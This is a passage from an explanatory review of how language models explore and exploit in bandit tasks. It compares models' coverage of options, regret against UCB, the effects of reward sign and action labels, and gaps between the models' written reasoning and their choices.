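With 20 buttons and 50 steps, it is better to stop trying new buttons early. Trying all 20 means pressing many mediocre ones, and too few steps are left to make up the loss. The agent that tries every button pulls ahead only at about step 63. With ten buttons, it pulls ahead at about step 30, well within the experiment's 50 steps.

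The objection therefore holds for 20 buttons but not for ten. Trying only 45 per cent of 20 buttons in 50 steps doesn't show that a model explored badly. Leaving more than half of them untried in a much longer run would show that, but the 100-step test used only ten buttons. The results with ten buttons are stronger evidence of greediness, because the models had time to benefit from exploring and had higher regret than UCB.

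### Newer models and reasoning models

All the models in the coverage study date from 2024 and were limited to 256 tokens per step, which left little room for reasoning. Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to transfer to larger models, but called for research on the most capable ones. Later experiments suggest the figures still describe small models fairly well, but some newer models explore about as much as UCB, at least with only two or three options.

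In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) report some of the worst results for a small model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which was also in the coverage study, on a bandit task modelled on that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with 20 runs of 500 steps at each temperature.

| Chooser | Suffix failures | Share of steps on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 18 |
| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 49 |
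| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 35 |

The figures at temperature 0 are consistent with the model choosing the best arm at every step in two runs and never choosing it in the other 18. The textbook Greedy algorithm did much better because it has to try every arm once before it settles on one.

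Raising the temperature to 1 hardly helped, but at 1.5 the suffix failures disappeared. However, the model then gave more invalid answers and could not consistently stay with the best arm, so its regret was still about twice that of UCB.

*TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models without written reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89 per cent of the time, the larger Qwen3-8B 37.5 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B 32 per cent and Microsoft's Phi-2 25 per cent. The models often picked an option at random and then stuck with it even when it was not the best. Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason when it was supposed to give only an answer, so its low score may partly reflect the ban on reasoning.

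Small models do not always settle on one option and stop trying the others. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) tested models over 300 steps, and before any special training its model did not show the pattern of suffix failures, in which a model never returns to the best arm after some point in a run. Across runs, the share of steps it spent on the best arm clustered around a middle value instead of splitting between nearly all and nearly none. It still had higher regret than the trained versions.

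Instructions to explore may also matter. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that in three-armed and five-armed tasks, models not directly told to explore often committed early to a worse arm. But an instruction alone is probably not enough. In 2024, GPT-4 still had suffix failures in seven of ten runs when a hint was the only addition to the basic prompt.

Models built to reason at length before answering have done better. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, alongside ordinary models from the same companies. In a two-armed task of 300 steps, the models in their stronger reasoning modes had regret close to UCB's.

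Most of the ordinary models in that study explored too much. The researchers estimated how quickly random variation in each agent's choices shrank as it gained experience of an arm. A score of 0 means the randomness never shrinks, 0.5 is the theoretical optimum, and anything higher means the agent settles too soon. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 0, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 without reasoning and 0.39 with it. Only o3-mini scored above 0.5. It is a reasoning model, but it committed too early to whichever arm was ahead, so reasoning ability does not guarantee enough exploration.

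In the two-armed task, however, an agent that tries each arm once and then chooses greedily will usually do well. The arms' averages usually lie far apart compared with the noise, so a single trial of each puts them in the right order about nine times in ten.

Austin and colleagues tested the newest models in these plain bandit experiments: Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The task had three actions, and the prompt gave the average reward of each action so far. When the actions were labelled with random strings, such as f4tjo5, the models generally tried about as many actions as UCB did.

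Models that tried a similar number of options did not always get similar results. Austin and colleagues scaled regret so that 0 is perfect play and 1 is always choosing the worst option. Without noise in the rewards, UCB and Gemini both scored 0.15, Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16 depending on the story in the prompt, and OLMo scored between 0.29 and 0.47. OLMo lost reward mainly because of how it used the options.

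These conditions are much easier than those of the coverage study. An agent needs only three steps to try every action, one noiseless reward reveals an action's value, and the prompt supplies the averages. The results show that newer models can try every option on a short list, but not whether they would do the same with 10 or 20 options, noisy rewards and a raw history. Under those harder conditions, Gemma 2 tried 65 per cent of the options when there were 10 and 45 per cent when there were 20.

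## How rewards in the prompt change the probability of the next choice

Coverage figures show that models leave options untried, but not why a model keeps returning to one option. The reason is hard to tell from full runs, because a greedy agent keeps pressing its best button, which soon becomes the most frequent and most recent one too. An agent that merely copied its history could produce a very similar list of presses.

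Researchers can separate these causes by writing the prompt's history of presses and rewards themselves. They change one feature of the history, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and record the probability of each possible next action. If the probabilities change, the altered feature must be responsible. However, the method covers only a single choice, and the model might never have produced such a history itself.

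### One history with ten buttons

In an example with ten buttons, Schmied and colleagues use a history in which blue was pressed three times and gave a reward of 1 each time, green was pressed once and gave 0, and red was pressed once and gave 2. The other seven colours are untried. They plotted the probability that each of the three Gemma 2 models gave to every button, and describe the action probabilities as "overly high" in the presence of rewards. A model that puts most of its probability on one tried button will keep pressing it, which would explain why coverage stops rising.

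They call this excessive with good reason, because the case for trying an untried button is even stronger here than the case for trying yellow in the five-button example. With medium noise, a single reward of 2 suggests that red's true average is only about 1, and there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of the seven untried buttons has a higher average.

The cause of the concentration is harder to establish. Red has the highest average reward but is also the button pressed most recently, so a high probability for red could come from greed or from copying the last line. Blue has the most presses and the largest total reward, so a high probability for blue could come from copying the most common word or from adding up rewards instead of averaging them.

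The illustration also has no version without rewards, so its single history shows that the probabilities are concentrated, but not whether the rewards caused this. If the same five presses produced equally concentrated probabilities without the rewards, the rewards could not be the cause.

### Repeating one action up to 100 times

A larger experiment by Schmied and colleagues separates copying from reward-seeking. They began with histories of 2 to 10 random button presses, so the model's own preferences did not affect them. They then repeated the last press up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each of the ten buttons after each version of the history. They tested five colours as the repeated button, with five starting histories for each.

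The researchers measured the model's certainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = − [ p(a₁) · log p(a₁) + … + p(a₁₀) · log p(a₁₀) ]

Entropy is 0 when one button has all the probability and highest when all ten are equally likely. If repetition concentrates a model's probability on one button, entropy falls as repetitions increase.

| Model | Choices of the most frequent action | Correlation between repetitions and entropy |
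|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 96% | −0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14% | +0.61 |

The 2B model copied the repeated button almost every time, and its choices became more certain as the number of repetitions increased. Even with ten or fewer repetitions, about 70 per cent of its choices went to the most frequent button. RL fine-tuning weakened this frequency bias but did not remove it. The 27B model instead mostly chose the button with the best rewards.

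When a button was both the most frequent and the greedy choice, the researchers counted it as greedy. A choice therefore counts as frequent only if the history contained a better button, so the 96 per cent figure is strong evidence that the 2B model ignored rewards.

The same rule could hide some copying by the 27B model, because a copied button counts as greedy whenever it is also the best. Schmied and colleagues describe such overlaps as rare, and the 2B result supports this. The 2B model copies so consistently that it would have chosen the overlapping buttons too, and those choices would have counted as greedy, yet only 4 per cent of its choices fell outside the frequent class.

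The entropy of the 27B model's next choice rose as one button was repeated more. Perhaps some probability moved from the greedy button to the repeated one, which would spread the distribution out. Entropy alone cannot confirm this, because it does not show which buttons gained or lost probability.

The test also doesn't separate frequency from recency, because repeating the last press makes a button more frequent and fills the end of the history with it. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models' choices matched a simple strategy based on recent results 78 to 91 per cent of the time, a much stronger recency bias than people had. The 2B model may therefore have copied the button partly because it came last. Scattering the repeated presses through the history and ending with a different button would separate the two effects.

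Repetition also affects newer models, even in tasks without rewards. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 165 decisions from a text game about household chores. The prompt included advice on how to do the chore, and the researchers varied how often it mentioned an object, such as a microwave, from zero to eight times, without changing the length of the advice. The more often the word appeared, the more the model favoured the matching action, such as opening the microwave, even though that action was useless at that moment. Replacing the word greatly weakened the preference, while replacing an unrelated word that appeared equally often had little effect.

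A bad outcome may not cancel this effect. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) whose history contained a failed request to a software tool and the error message. On average, the probability of choosing that request from four candidates rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan kept the request the same and replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement or a report of success. The mere presence of the request in the history accounted for 83 per cent of the increase. Larger models copied less, but they did not make better use of the error messages. This fits the contrast between the two Gemma models, although all six models Gumaan tested are smaller than Gemma 2 2B.

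### Removing or reversing the rewards

The ten-button illustration lacks a comparison without rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on programming tasks. They showed Qwen3.5-9B ten earlier attempts at a task and then sampled 500 new programs. The table gives the share of new programs that reproduced the best or the worst of the earlier ones.

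| What the prompt contained | Reproduced the best | Reproduced the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Earlier programs, no rewards | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Earlier programs, true rewards | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Earlier programs, flipped rewards | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Showing the model programs in the prompt made it reproduce them more often. When the prompt left out the rewards, the worst program's probability rose more than the best program's. Including the true rewards shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but only slightly. The researchers estimated that a program's reward had about 14 per cent as much influence on the probability of repeating it as its presence in the prompt.

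The rewards also did little to improve the answers. Kwon and colleagues tested six models on 60 programming problems each. Examples with true rewards led to better answers than all three alternatives (no examples, random rewards and flipped rewards) in only 14 of the 360 cases.

Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion, that models' improvement depends on the rewards in the prompt. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort customer queries and other short texts into as many as 150 categories. After each guess, they added a line to the prompt with the text, the guess and whether it was correct. With this feedback, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 6 to 72 per cent on a set with 77 categories. When the researchers removed or reversed the feedback, the models barely improved. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) also reports that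 performance dropped without the reward.

The results may disagree because the tasks differ. A model can often judge a program by reading it, so the reward adds little. In the category task, it can hardly tell a wrong category from a right one until the feedback arrives. Bandit problems are similar, because only the reward distinguishes a good red button from a bad green one. The small effect in programming is therefore a poor guide to how strongly rewards influence a bandit choice, and the 27B Gemma model clearly used the rewards.

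Negative feedback hurt learning even in the category task. The simplest method that Monea and colleagues tried put every past guess in the prompt, and it did not learn effectively. It worked well when it kept only the correct guesses. This result fits the idea that models tend to copy wrong answers along with right ones.

### Neutral, helpful and misleading labels

In experiments published by Austin and colleagues in August 2026, the models mostly produced their own histories over ten steps, but the researchers changed only the names of the actions or the size and sign of the rewards between versions of the task.

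The three actions have average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The prompt presents them as the arms of a bandit, as fields on a farm, or as clothes to recommend to a customer. The labels come in four kinds:

- neutral strings of letters and digits
- ranks, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- words of praise or blame, such as "excellent" and "awful"
- things whose value a model could guess, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

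Helpful labels match the rewards. In the misleading version, the best and worst actions swap labels. The table gives regret, scaled from 0 to 1, for the farm story without noise.

| Labels | Qwen3-32B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Praise or blame, helpful | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
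| Praise or blame, misleading | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Types of land, helpful | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Types of land, misleading | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.15 |

UCB also scores 0.15. It tries each action once, losing 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 in reward, and then stays with the best. Always choosing the worst action would lose 50 at each of ten steps, or 500 in total, and 75/500 is 0.15. A model can beat UCB when a helpful label leads it straight to the best action.

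With neutral labels, only OLMo fell well short of UCB. It tried an average of 2.5 actions in the bandit story, 1.4 in the farm story and 1.2 in the clothing story, so most of its regret came from leaving actions untried. Its 0.47 in the farm story is close to the 0.50 an agent would average by picking one action at random and always repeating it.

Gemini resisted most misleading labels, but not those in the clothing story. In one run, the customer lived in a cold climate and the tank top had the highest reward, 75. Gemini had tried a flannel shirt, with a reward of 25, and a midweight T-shirt, with a reward of 50. In its written reasoning, it dismissed the untried tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It then chose the flannel shirt again, despite the low reward, because flannel suits cold weather.

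Like a greedy run, such a run has low coverage and often repeats the best action tried so far. But the rewards are not the main reason the best action remains untried. A test of greediness therefore needs labels that don't suggest that one action has a higher reward than another.

Even neutral labels do not guarantee good exploration. When Austin and colleagues replaced the average rewards in the prompt with a raw list of past rewards, the number of actions Qwen3-32B tried fell from 3.0 to 2.2 in the bandit story and to 2.0 in the farm story. The smaller Qwen3-8B tried only 1.6 actions in either story even with the averages, while Qwen3-14B tried all three.

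The researchers also ran a version with five actions. Its labels were apparently ranks, because the three-action results printed beside it match those for rank labels. With misleading labels, Qwen3-32B tried between 1.1 and 1.6 of the five actions, depending on the story, and OLMo tried between 1.5 and 1.8. Gemini tried 4.9 in the farm story but only 2.7 in the bandit story, where its regret rose from 0.27 with three actions to 0.60 with five.

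### Positive and negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, giving the three actions mean rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The best action still averages 25 more than the next, and regret is unchanged for any given sequence of choices. UCB's choices do not change either, because the score of every tried action falls by 100, which keeps their order the same.

The language models' choices did change. The table gives the average number of actions tried in ten steps without noise, including versions with all rewards divided by 100.

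| Model, labels and story | 75, 50, 25 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 | −25, −50, −75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, neutral, farm | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| OLMo, neutral, clothing | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, misleading ranks, bandit | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, misleading ranks, clothing | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Negative rewards led OLMo and Qwen3-32B to try nearly every action. On the farm with neutral labels, OLMo's regret fell from 0.47 to 0.14 when the large rewards became negative. Negative rewards also removed most of the effect of misleading labels. In the bandit story with misleading ranks, Qwen3-32B's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. Gemini changed little because it already tried almost every action in most versions.

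Both models explored much more with positive rewards below 1 than with positive rewards between 25 and 75, although the two tasks differ only in their units.

In a full run, each new reward changes the history, so the effect of any single reward is hard to isolate. The researchers ran a test with only one reward. They forced the model to start with the action whose label sounded best and varied its reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Then they checked whether the model chose a different action next, with 20 runs for each configuration.

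Qwen3-32B and OLMo switched far more often after a negative reward than after a positive one, with an abrupt change around zero. For Gemini, the effect was weaker and appeared only in the clothing story with labels such as "tank top". Apart from the effect of sign, the probability of switching rose and fell irregularly with the size of the reward, with weak evidence of another threshold near 1 in some models and stories. The test included no rewards above 2, so it does not explain why rewards of 25 to 75 discouraged exploration more than rewards below 1.

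### Reading a reward against an expected scale

A model cannot tell from a single reward whether it is high or low for the task. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge it by a scale learned in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If positive numbers in that text usually accompany success and negative ones failure, an action that gives a reward of 25 would look good enough to repeat, even when another action gives 75.

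Such a scale would work much like the average that Overman and Bayati's greedy agent assumed for untried actions. If an agent assumes an average of 0 and all rewards are between 25 and 75, the first action it tries beats that average, so the agent keeps repeating it. If all rewards are between −75 and −25, each action it tries is worse than the assumed average, so the agent tries them all. The same greedy rule therefore produces very low coverage in the first task and full coverage in the second, much like OLMo's results on the farm.

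In the coverage study by Schmied and colleagues, the buttons' averages come from a distribution centred on 0, so it would be correct to assume an average reward of 0 for an untried button. A greedy agent would still stop trying new buttons too early. If it stayed with a button as long as that button's average reward was above 0 and otherwise moved to an untried one, it would try only about three of ten buttons in 50 steps with medium noise. The Gemma models tried two or three when they could not reason in writing.

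That similarity is only weak support, because many other rules would also produce low coverage. For example, Qwen2.5 3B's fixed set of five buttons does not fit a rule based on the sign of the reward. A better test would be to add the same positive number to every reward in the ten-button task. This would not change UCB's choices, but a model that treats positive rewards as good enough should explore less.

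The role of pre-training is also uncertain. Austin and colleagues inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not alter or examine the training text. Later training on instructions and human preferences could teach a model the same conventions. Studying models' internal activity, including their attention to rewarded examples, is a more direct way to investigate how a reward affects the next choice.

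The sign effect also has limits, because a negative reward can make a model leave one option without helping it find a good one. Negative rewards improved exploration in the three-action task because switching to any other action was useful. In the category task of Monea and colleagues, a wrong guess ruled out only one of dozens of categories, and including wrong guesses in the prompt hurt learning.

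### Warnings and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. The first warned that the action names might be misleading and might not correlate with reward. The second kept this warning and added "Make sure to explore". The table gives regret in the farm story with the large positive rewards and no noise.

| Model and labels | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction |
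|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, misleading ranks | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B, helpful ranks | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| OLMo, misleading ranks | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, helpful ranks | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, neutral | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

When the ranks were misleading, the warning roughly halved regret in the farm story but was less reliable elsewhere. In the clothing story, it lowered OLMo's regret with misleading ranks only from 1.00 to 0.87, and adding the instruction to explore lowered it to 0.25. With both additions, the models tried all three actions in nearly every version, though OLMo and Qwen3-32B still missed some when labels such as "tank top" were misleading.

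When the labels are right, a model that trusts the label "Highest Reward" can choose the best action from the start, whereas one that follows the instruction to explore spends several steps on worse actions. Whether the additions help therefore depends on how reliable the labels are, which a user may not know in advance.

OLMo's results with neutral labels are the most relevant to greediness. The warning barely helped, since there was little in the labels to distrust, but the instruction to explore raised the number of actions tried from 1.4 to 3.0 and brought regret almost down to UCB's level. OLMo could therefore explore in this task but usually didn't unless told to. A hint alone did not fix GPT-4's failure to explore in 2024, but its task was harder, with five noisy arms and only a raw list of rewards.

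## Comparing what models work out with what they choose

A model could keep pressing the same button for two reasons. It might misjudge the options, for example by miscalculating the averages or failing to recognise that an untried button is worth pressing. Or it might judge them correctly and press the familiar button anyway (a knowing-doing gap). Better information could fix only the first fault.

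### The UCB test

Schmied and colleagues looked for the gap by having Gemma 2 27B write out its calculations before each choice, on 64 bandits of 50 steps each (3,200 choices). At each step, they prompted the model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute the UCB value of every button (approximately if necessary) and choose according to those values. They raised the limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens per step to leave room for the calculations. The model had to put its values between two markers so that a program could extract them. The researchers tested only the 27B model because the 2B and 9B models struggled with both the calculations and the markers.

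To score "knowing", the researchers computed the true UCB values from the same history and counted the model's written working as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. Its values did not have to match the true ones, because the model had trouble with logarithms and square roots.

To score "doing", they sorted each choice into one of three classes:

- **Optimal:** the button with the highest UCB value of all.
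- **Greedy:** the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried. If this was also the highest of all, the choice counted as optimal.
- **Other:** any other button.

"Greedy" therefore refers here to UCB values, not to average rewards as it usually does. The table gives each combination as a share of all steps.

| Choice | Working correct | Working wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.1% | 7.2% |
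| Optimal | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| Other | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| Total | 90.3% | 9.8% |

The model reasoned correctly at about nine steps in ten, but it made the optimal choice at fewer than a quarter of those steps.

The paper reports some of these figures inconsistently. It says greedy choices make up 58 per cent of steps with correct working, but 58 per cent is the share of all steps that have both correct working and a greedy choice. Among steps with correct working, the share is 58.1/90.3, or 64 per cent, as the paper's introduction states. The paper also gives the share of steps with correct working as 87 per cent in the main text and 89 per cent in the appendix, but the cells add up to 90 per cent. Only the total from the cells gives 64 per cent, while a total of 87 would give 67 per cent. None of these differences affects the conclusion.

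Schmied and colleagues also tried stronger prompts in preliminary experiments. In some, they told the model to prioritise untried actions, and in others they added that an action with an infinite UCB value is strictly better than the rest. They report similar findings with all these prompts but give no figures.

### What the model had to know

The scoring rules imply that a choice can count as greedy only while at least one button remains untried, though the paper does not spell this out. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried is also the best of all, so choosing it counts as optimal. The greedy choices in the table, 65 per cent of all steps, must therefore all come from steps at which the model could still have pressed a new button.

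At those steps, the highest correct value is infinity, because UCB assigns that value to any untried button. The model's working could therefore count as correct if it wrote "infinity" next to the untried buttons, even if it calculated nothing correctly. This makes the high score for knowing weak evidence that the model could weigh a high average against a small number of tries.

In a sample response from the paper, the model had pressed green seven times, blue four times and the other buttons not at all. It calculated a UCB value of 1.47 for green and 1.17 for blue, although its own formula gives 1.62 and 1.58. It correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite values, and added a note about exploring them later. Then it wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green, on the grounds that "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try".

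In this example, the model's action matches the conclusion of its reasoning. The mistake came earlier, when the model drew that conclusion from the list of values. It may have treated infinity as a sign that a button had no value yet. However, the stronger prompts also failed, and some of them said directly that infinite values were better, which counts against this explanation.

The prompt in this test also specifies the algorithm, UCB. A model can repeat the textbook rule that untried actions have infinite value even if it would not otherwise judge an untried button worth pressing. The prompt in the coverage experiments did not mention UCB, so the model's reasoning there may have been much worse. Still, the test shows that giving this model the rule was not enough to make it explore.

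The 58 per cent also depends on how long the model went without trying new buttons. If it left the last few buttons in a run untried, it faced the same decision at every later step, and each time it passed them over counted as another greedy choice. The 3,200 choices are therefore not independent.

Ties add a smaller uncertainty, because untried buttons all have the value infinity. If the scoring treated only one of them as optimal, it would have counted a press of any other untried button as "other". Some of the 10.6 per cent in that category could then be exploratory presses, but the greedy share would not change.

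### A repeat with three arms

With fewer arms, a model can soon try them all, and then it has to do the arithmetic to find the right one. *PaperGuide* (2026), which is mainly about training small models to read scientific papers, includes a three-arm version of the test. It again uses 64 bandits of 50 steps, but with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen's working was correct at 13.7 per cent of steps, and it chose the right arm at 41.6 per cent of those. Guessing among three arms would identify the best one about a third of the time, so the 13.7 per cent score probably reflects some steps at which the model did not finish the calculation. The knowing-doing gap refers to working out the best arm but choosing another, whereas Qwen mostly failed to work out the best arm. The experiment used a different model and a different number of arms from the original, so it is unclear which change lowered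 the score.

UCB values can be close once every arm has been tried. In an example from *When Greedy Wins*, one arm averages 1.723 after ten tries and another averages 0.995 after two. Their UCB values are 2.27 and 2.23, so a small error in either could reverse the order. The model correctly named the first arm, but a greedy chooser would have named it too.

### Testing exploitation and exploration separately

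The UCB test combines reading the history, calculating values and acting on them. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tests exploitation and exploration separately. Its August 2026 version covers models up to GPT-5.2.

In the simplest exploitation test, the model saw a prewritten history with the same number of rewards for each of five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not perform well, and tended to do worse when the history was longer or the two best averages were closer together.

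Harris and Slivkins suggest that misjudging the averages partly explains why GPT-4 failed in the 2024 bandit experiments when it had only a raw history. It cannot be the whole explanation, because adding the averages to GPT-4's basic prompt let it pick the best arm so far but did not make it explore, and most runs still ended in suffix failure.

Harris and Slivkins also conclude that language models exploit worse than linear regression, a standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. This need not contradict GPT-5-mini's perfect score, because it concerns a harder task called a contextual bandit, in which the best action changes with the situation. In one version, numbers on a screen affect each button's reward. The model is given past numbers and rewards, and must choose a button for a set of numbers that may not have appeared before. It has to work out how the numbers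 affect the rewards, so averaging each button's rewards is not enough.

Linear regression has an advantage in that version because the rewards follow a linear rule. But it also won when the researchers replaced the numbers with descriptions of objects in a room and used a non-linear rule. It chose correctly about 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse in every set-up.

These results don't refute the UCB test, because recent models can find the best average in a plain list of rewards, which is all that exploitation requires in the button task. Models struggle when inferring a relationship from many noisy examples, and in such tasks an agent may choose badly because its estimates are wrong.

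The study's results on exploration are more favourable to the models, but the word has a different sense here. The models proposed a short list of candidates from a very large set, such as film titles, and a UCB algorithm then chose which ones to try. With ten films on the list, the reward was 735 when Mistral-7B picked them, 672 when Qwen2.5 did and 570 when they were random. The models' knowledge of films helped them find promising options. But because the algorithm chose which films to try, the result does not show whether the models would have tried every film on their lists.

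### Splitting regret into belief and decision errors

In September 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published a way to measure how much a model loses through wrong beliefs and how much through acting against them. They ask the model for the probability of an event and, in a separate conversation, for a decision whose costs depend on that event. This gives three actions to compare:

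- a\*, the best action given the true probability
- a_b, the best action given the probability the model reported
- a_m, the action the model actually chose

With L(a) for the expected loss of action a under the true probability, regret splits as follows:

total regret = L(a_m) − L(a\*)

belief loss = L(a_b) − L(a\*)

optimisation residual = L(a_m) − L(a_b)

The last two add up to the first. Suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 3, a missed storm has a loss of 7, and the true probability of a storm is 0.4. Warning has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and not warning has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. Warning is therefore better, as it is whenever the probability of a storm is above 0.3.

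| Reported probability | Model's action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no warning | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | no warning | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | warning | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The first row shows a knowing-doing gap, in which the model reports the right probability and then takes the wrong action. In the second row, the action follows sensibly from a wrong belief. The residual is negative in the third row because the model acts better than its reported belief would suggest.

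In the main experiment, models saw a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. They estimated the probability of the outcome for a new case and made decisions under nine cost ratios. The table below gives average results with five features. The largest possible regret is 1.

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
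| GPT-5.5 | none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | minimal | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

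Reasoning removed most of the residual for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, but did not make their beliefs more accurate. With three features, GPT-5.5's residual fell from 0.022 without reasoning to 0.000 with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a small residual with or without reasoning. With one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no regret when they reasoned.

Even the remaining belief loss may not be a mistake. In the task, the probability depends only on how many features a case has, but the prompt does not include this information. A model that looked only at past cases with exactly the same features could reasonably reach a different estimate. When Sun and colleagues used that estimate as the standard, the total regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero.

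A residual may arise because the model can't find the best action for a given probability, or because it bases its decision on a different probability from the one it reports. To tell these apart, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, it chose the action they implied every time. Without reasoning, it did so only 87.7 per cent of the time, so it sometimes failed to find the best action even when given the probability. Random choice between the two actions would have agreed half the time.

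### The gap in recent models

Recent models still show a gap between their stated judgement and their actions, though reasoning often narrows it. None of the tests on newer models repeats the central case of the UCB test, in which a model identifies an untried option as best but does not try it. Sun and colleagues, for example, gave models all the evidence at once, so there was nothing to gain from exploring.

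Reasoning also helped in a test of tool use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares a model's judgement of whether a task needs an external tool with whether it calls the tool. Its measure is the percentage of cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, this difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. Because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out, the difference can be near zero even when a model's judgements and actions sometimes disagree.

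Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a smaller improvement from reasoning when OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its past moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. Some of the remaining loss may be measurement error, because the estimated preferences are crude. They predicted only 45 per cent of new moves made after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

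Their study also suggests that a written calculation may accompany a choice without producing it. By interrupting the model's reasoning and forcing a choice, the researchers found that its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the text. When the text stated a commitment to a move, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. The text did have some influence, because when the researchers inserted reasoning from another decision, the model's forced choice followed that reasoning.

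The clearest gap in recent models comes from a longer task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had models manage an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems developed, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Each week, the model wrote down what it believed was happening and then placed an order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played 50 versions of the task.

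All four models identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their costs differed much more. On a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a statistical algorithm given the same information as the model, their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two models did worse than the simple rule, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the two that did better than it.

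A model can recognise that the port is congested without knowing how many extra units to order. The statistical algorithm also had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words. The models' low scores therefore reflect errors of calculation as well as failures to act on a correct judgement.

A gap between judgement and action can also make a model do too much as well as too little. In the versions with long-lasting problems, each model ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks when it had correctly identified a problem, partly because the problems it noticed tended to be severe. But the two lowest-scoring models ran out least often in those weeks, and they appear from their records to have paid more for protection than it was worth. In the UCB test, by contrast, the model mostly stayed with a button it had already tried.

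## Explanations from fitted learning models and internal activity

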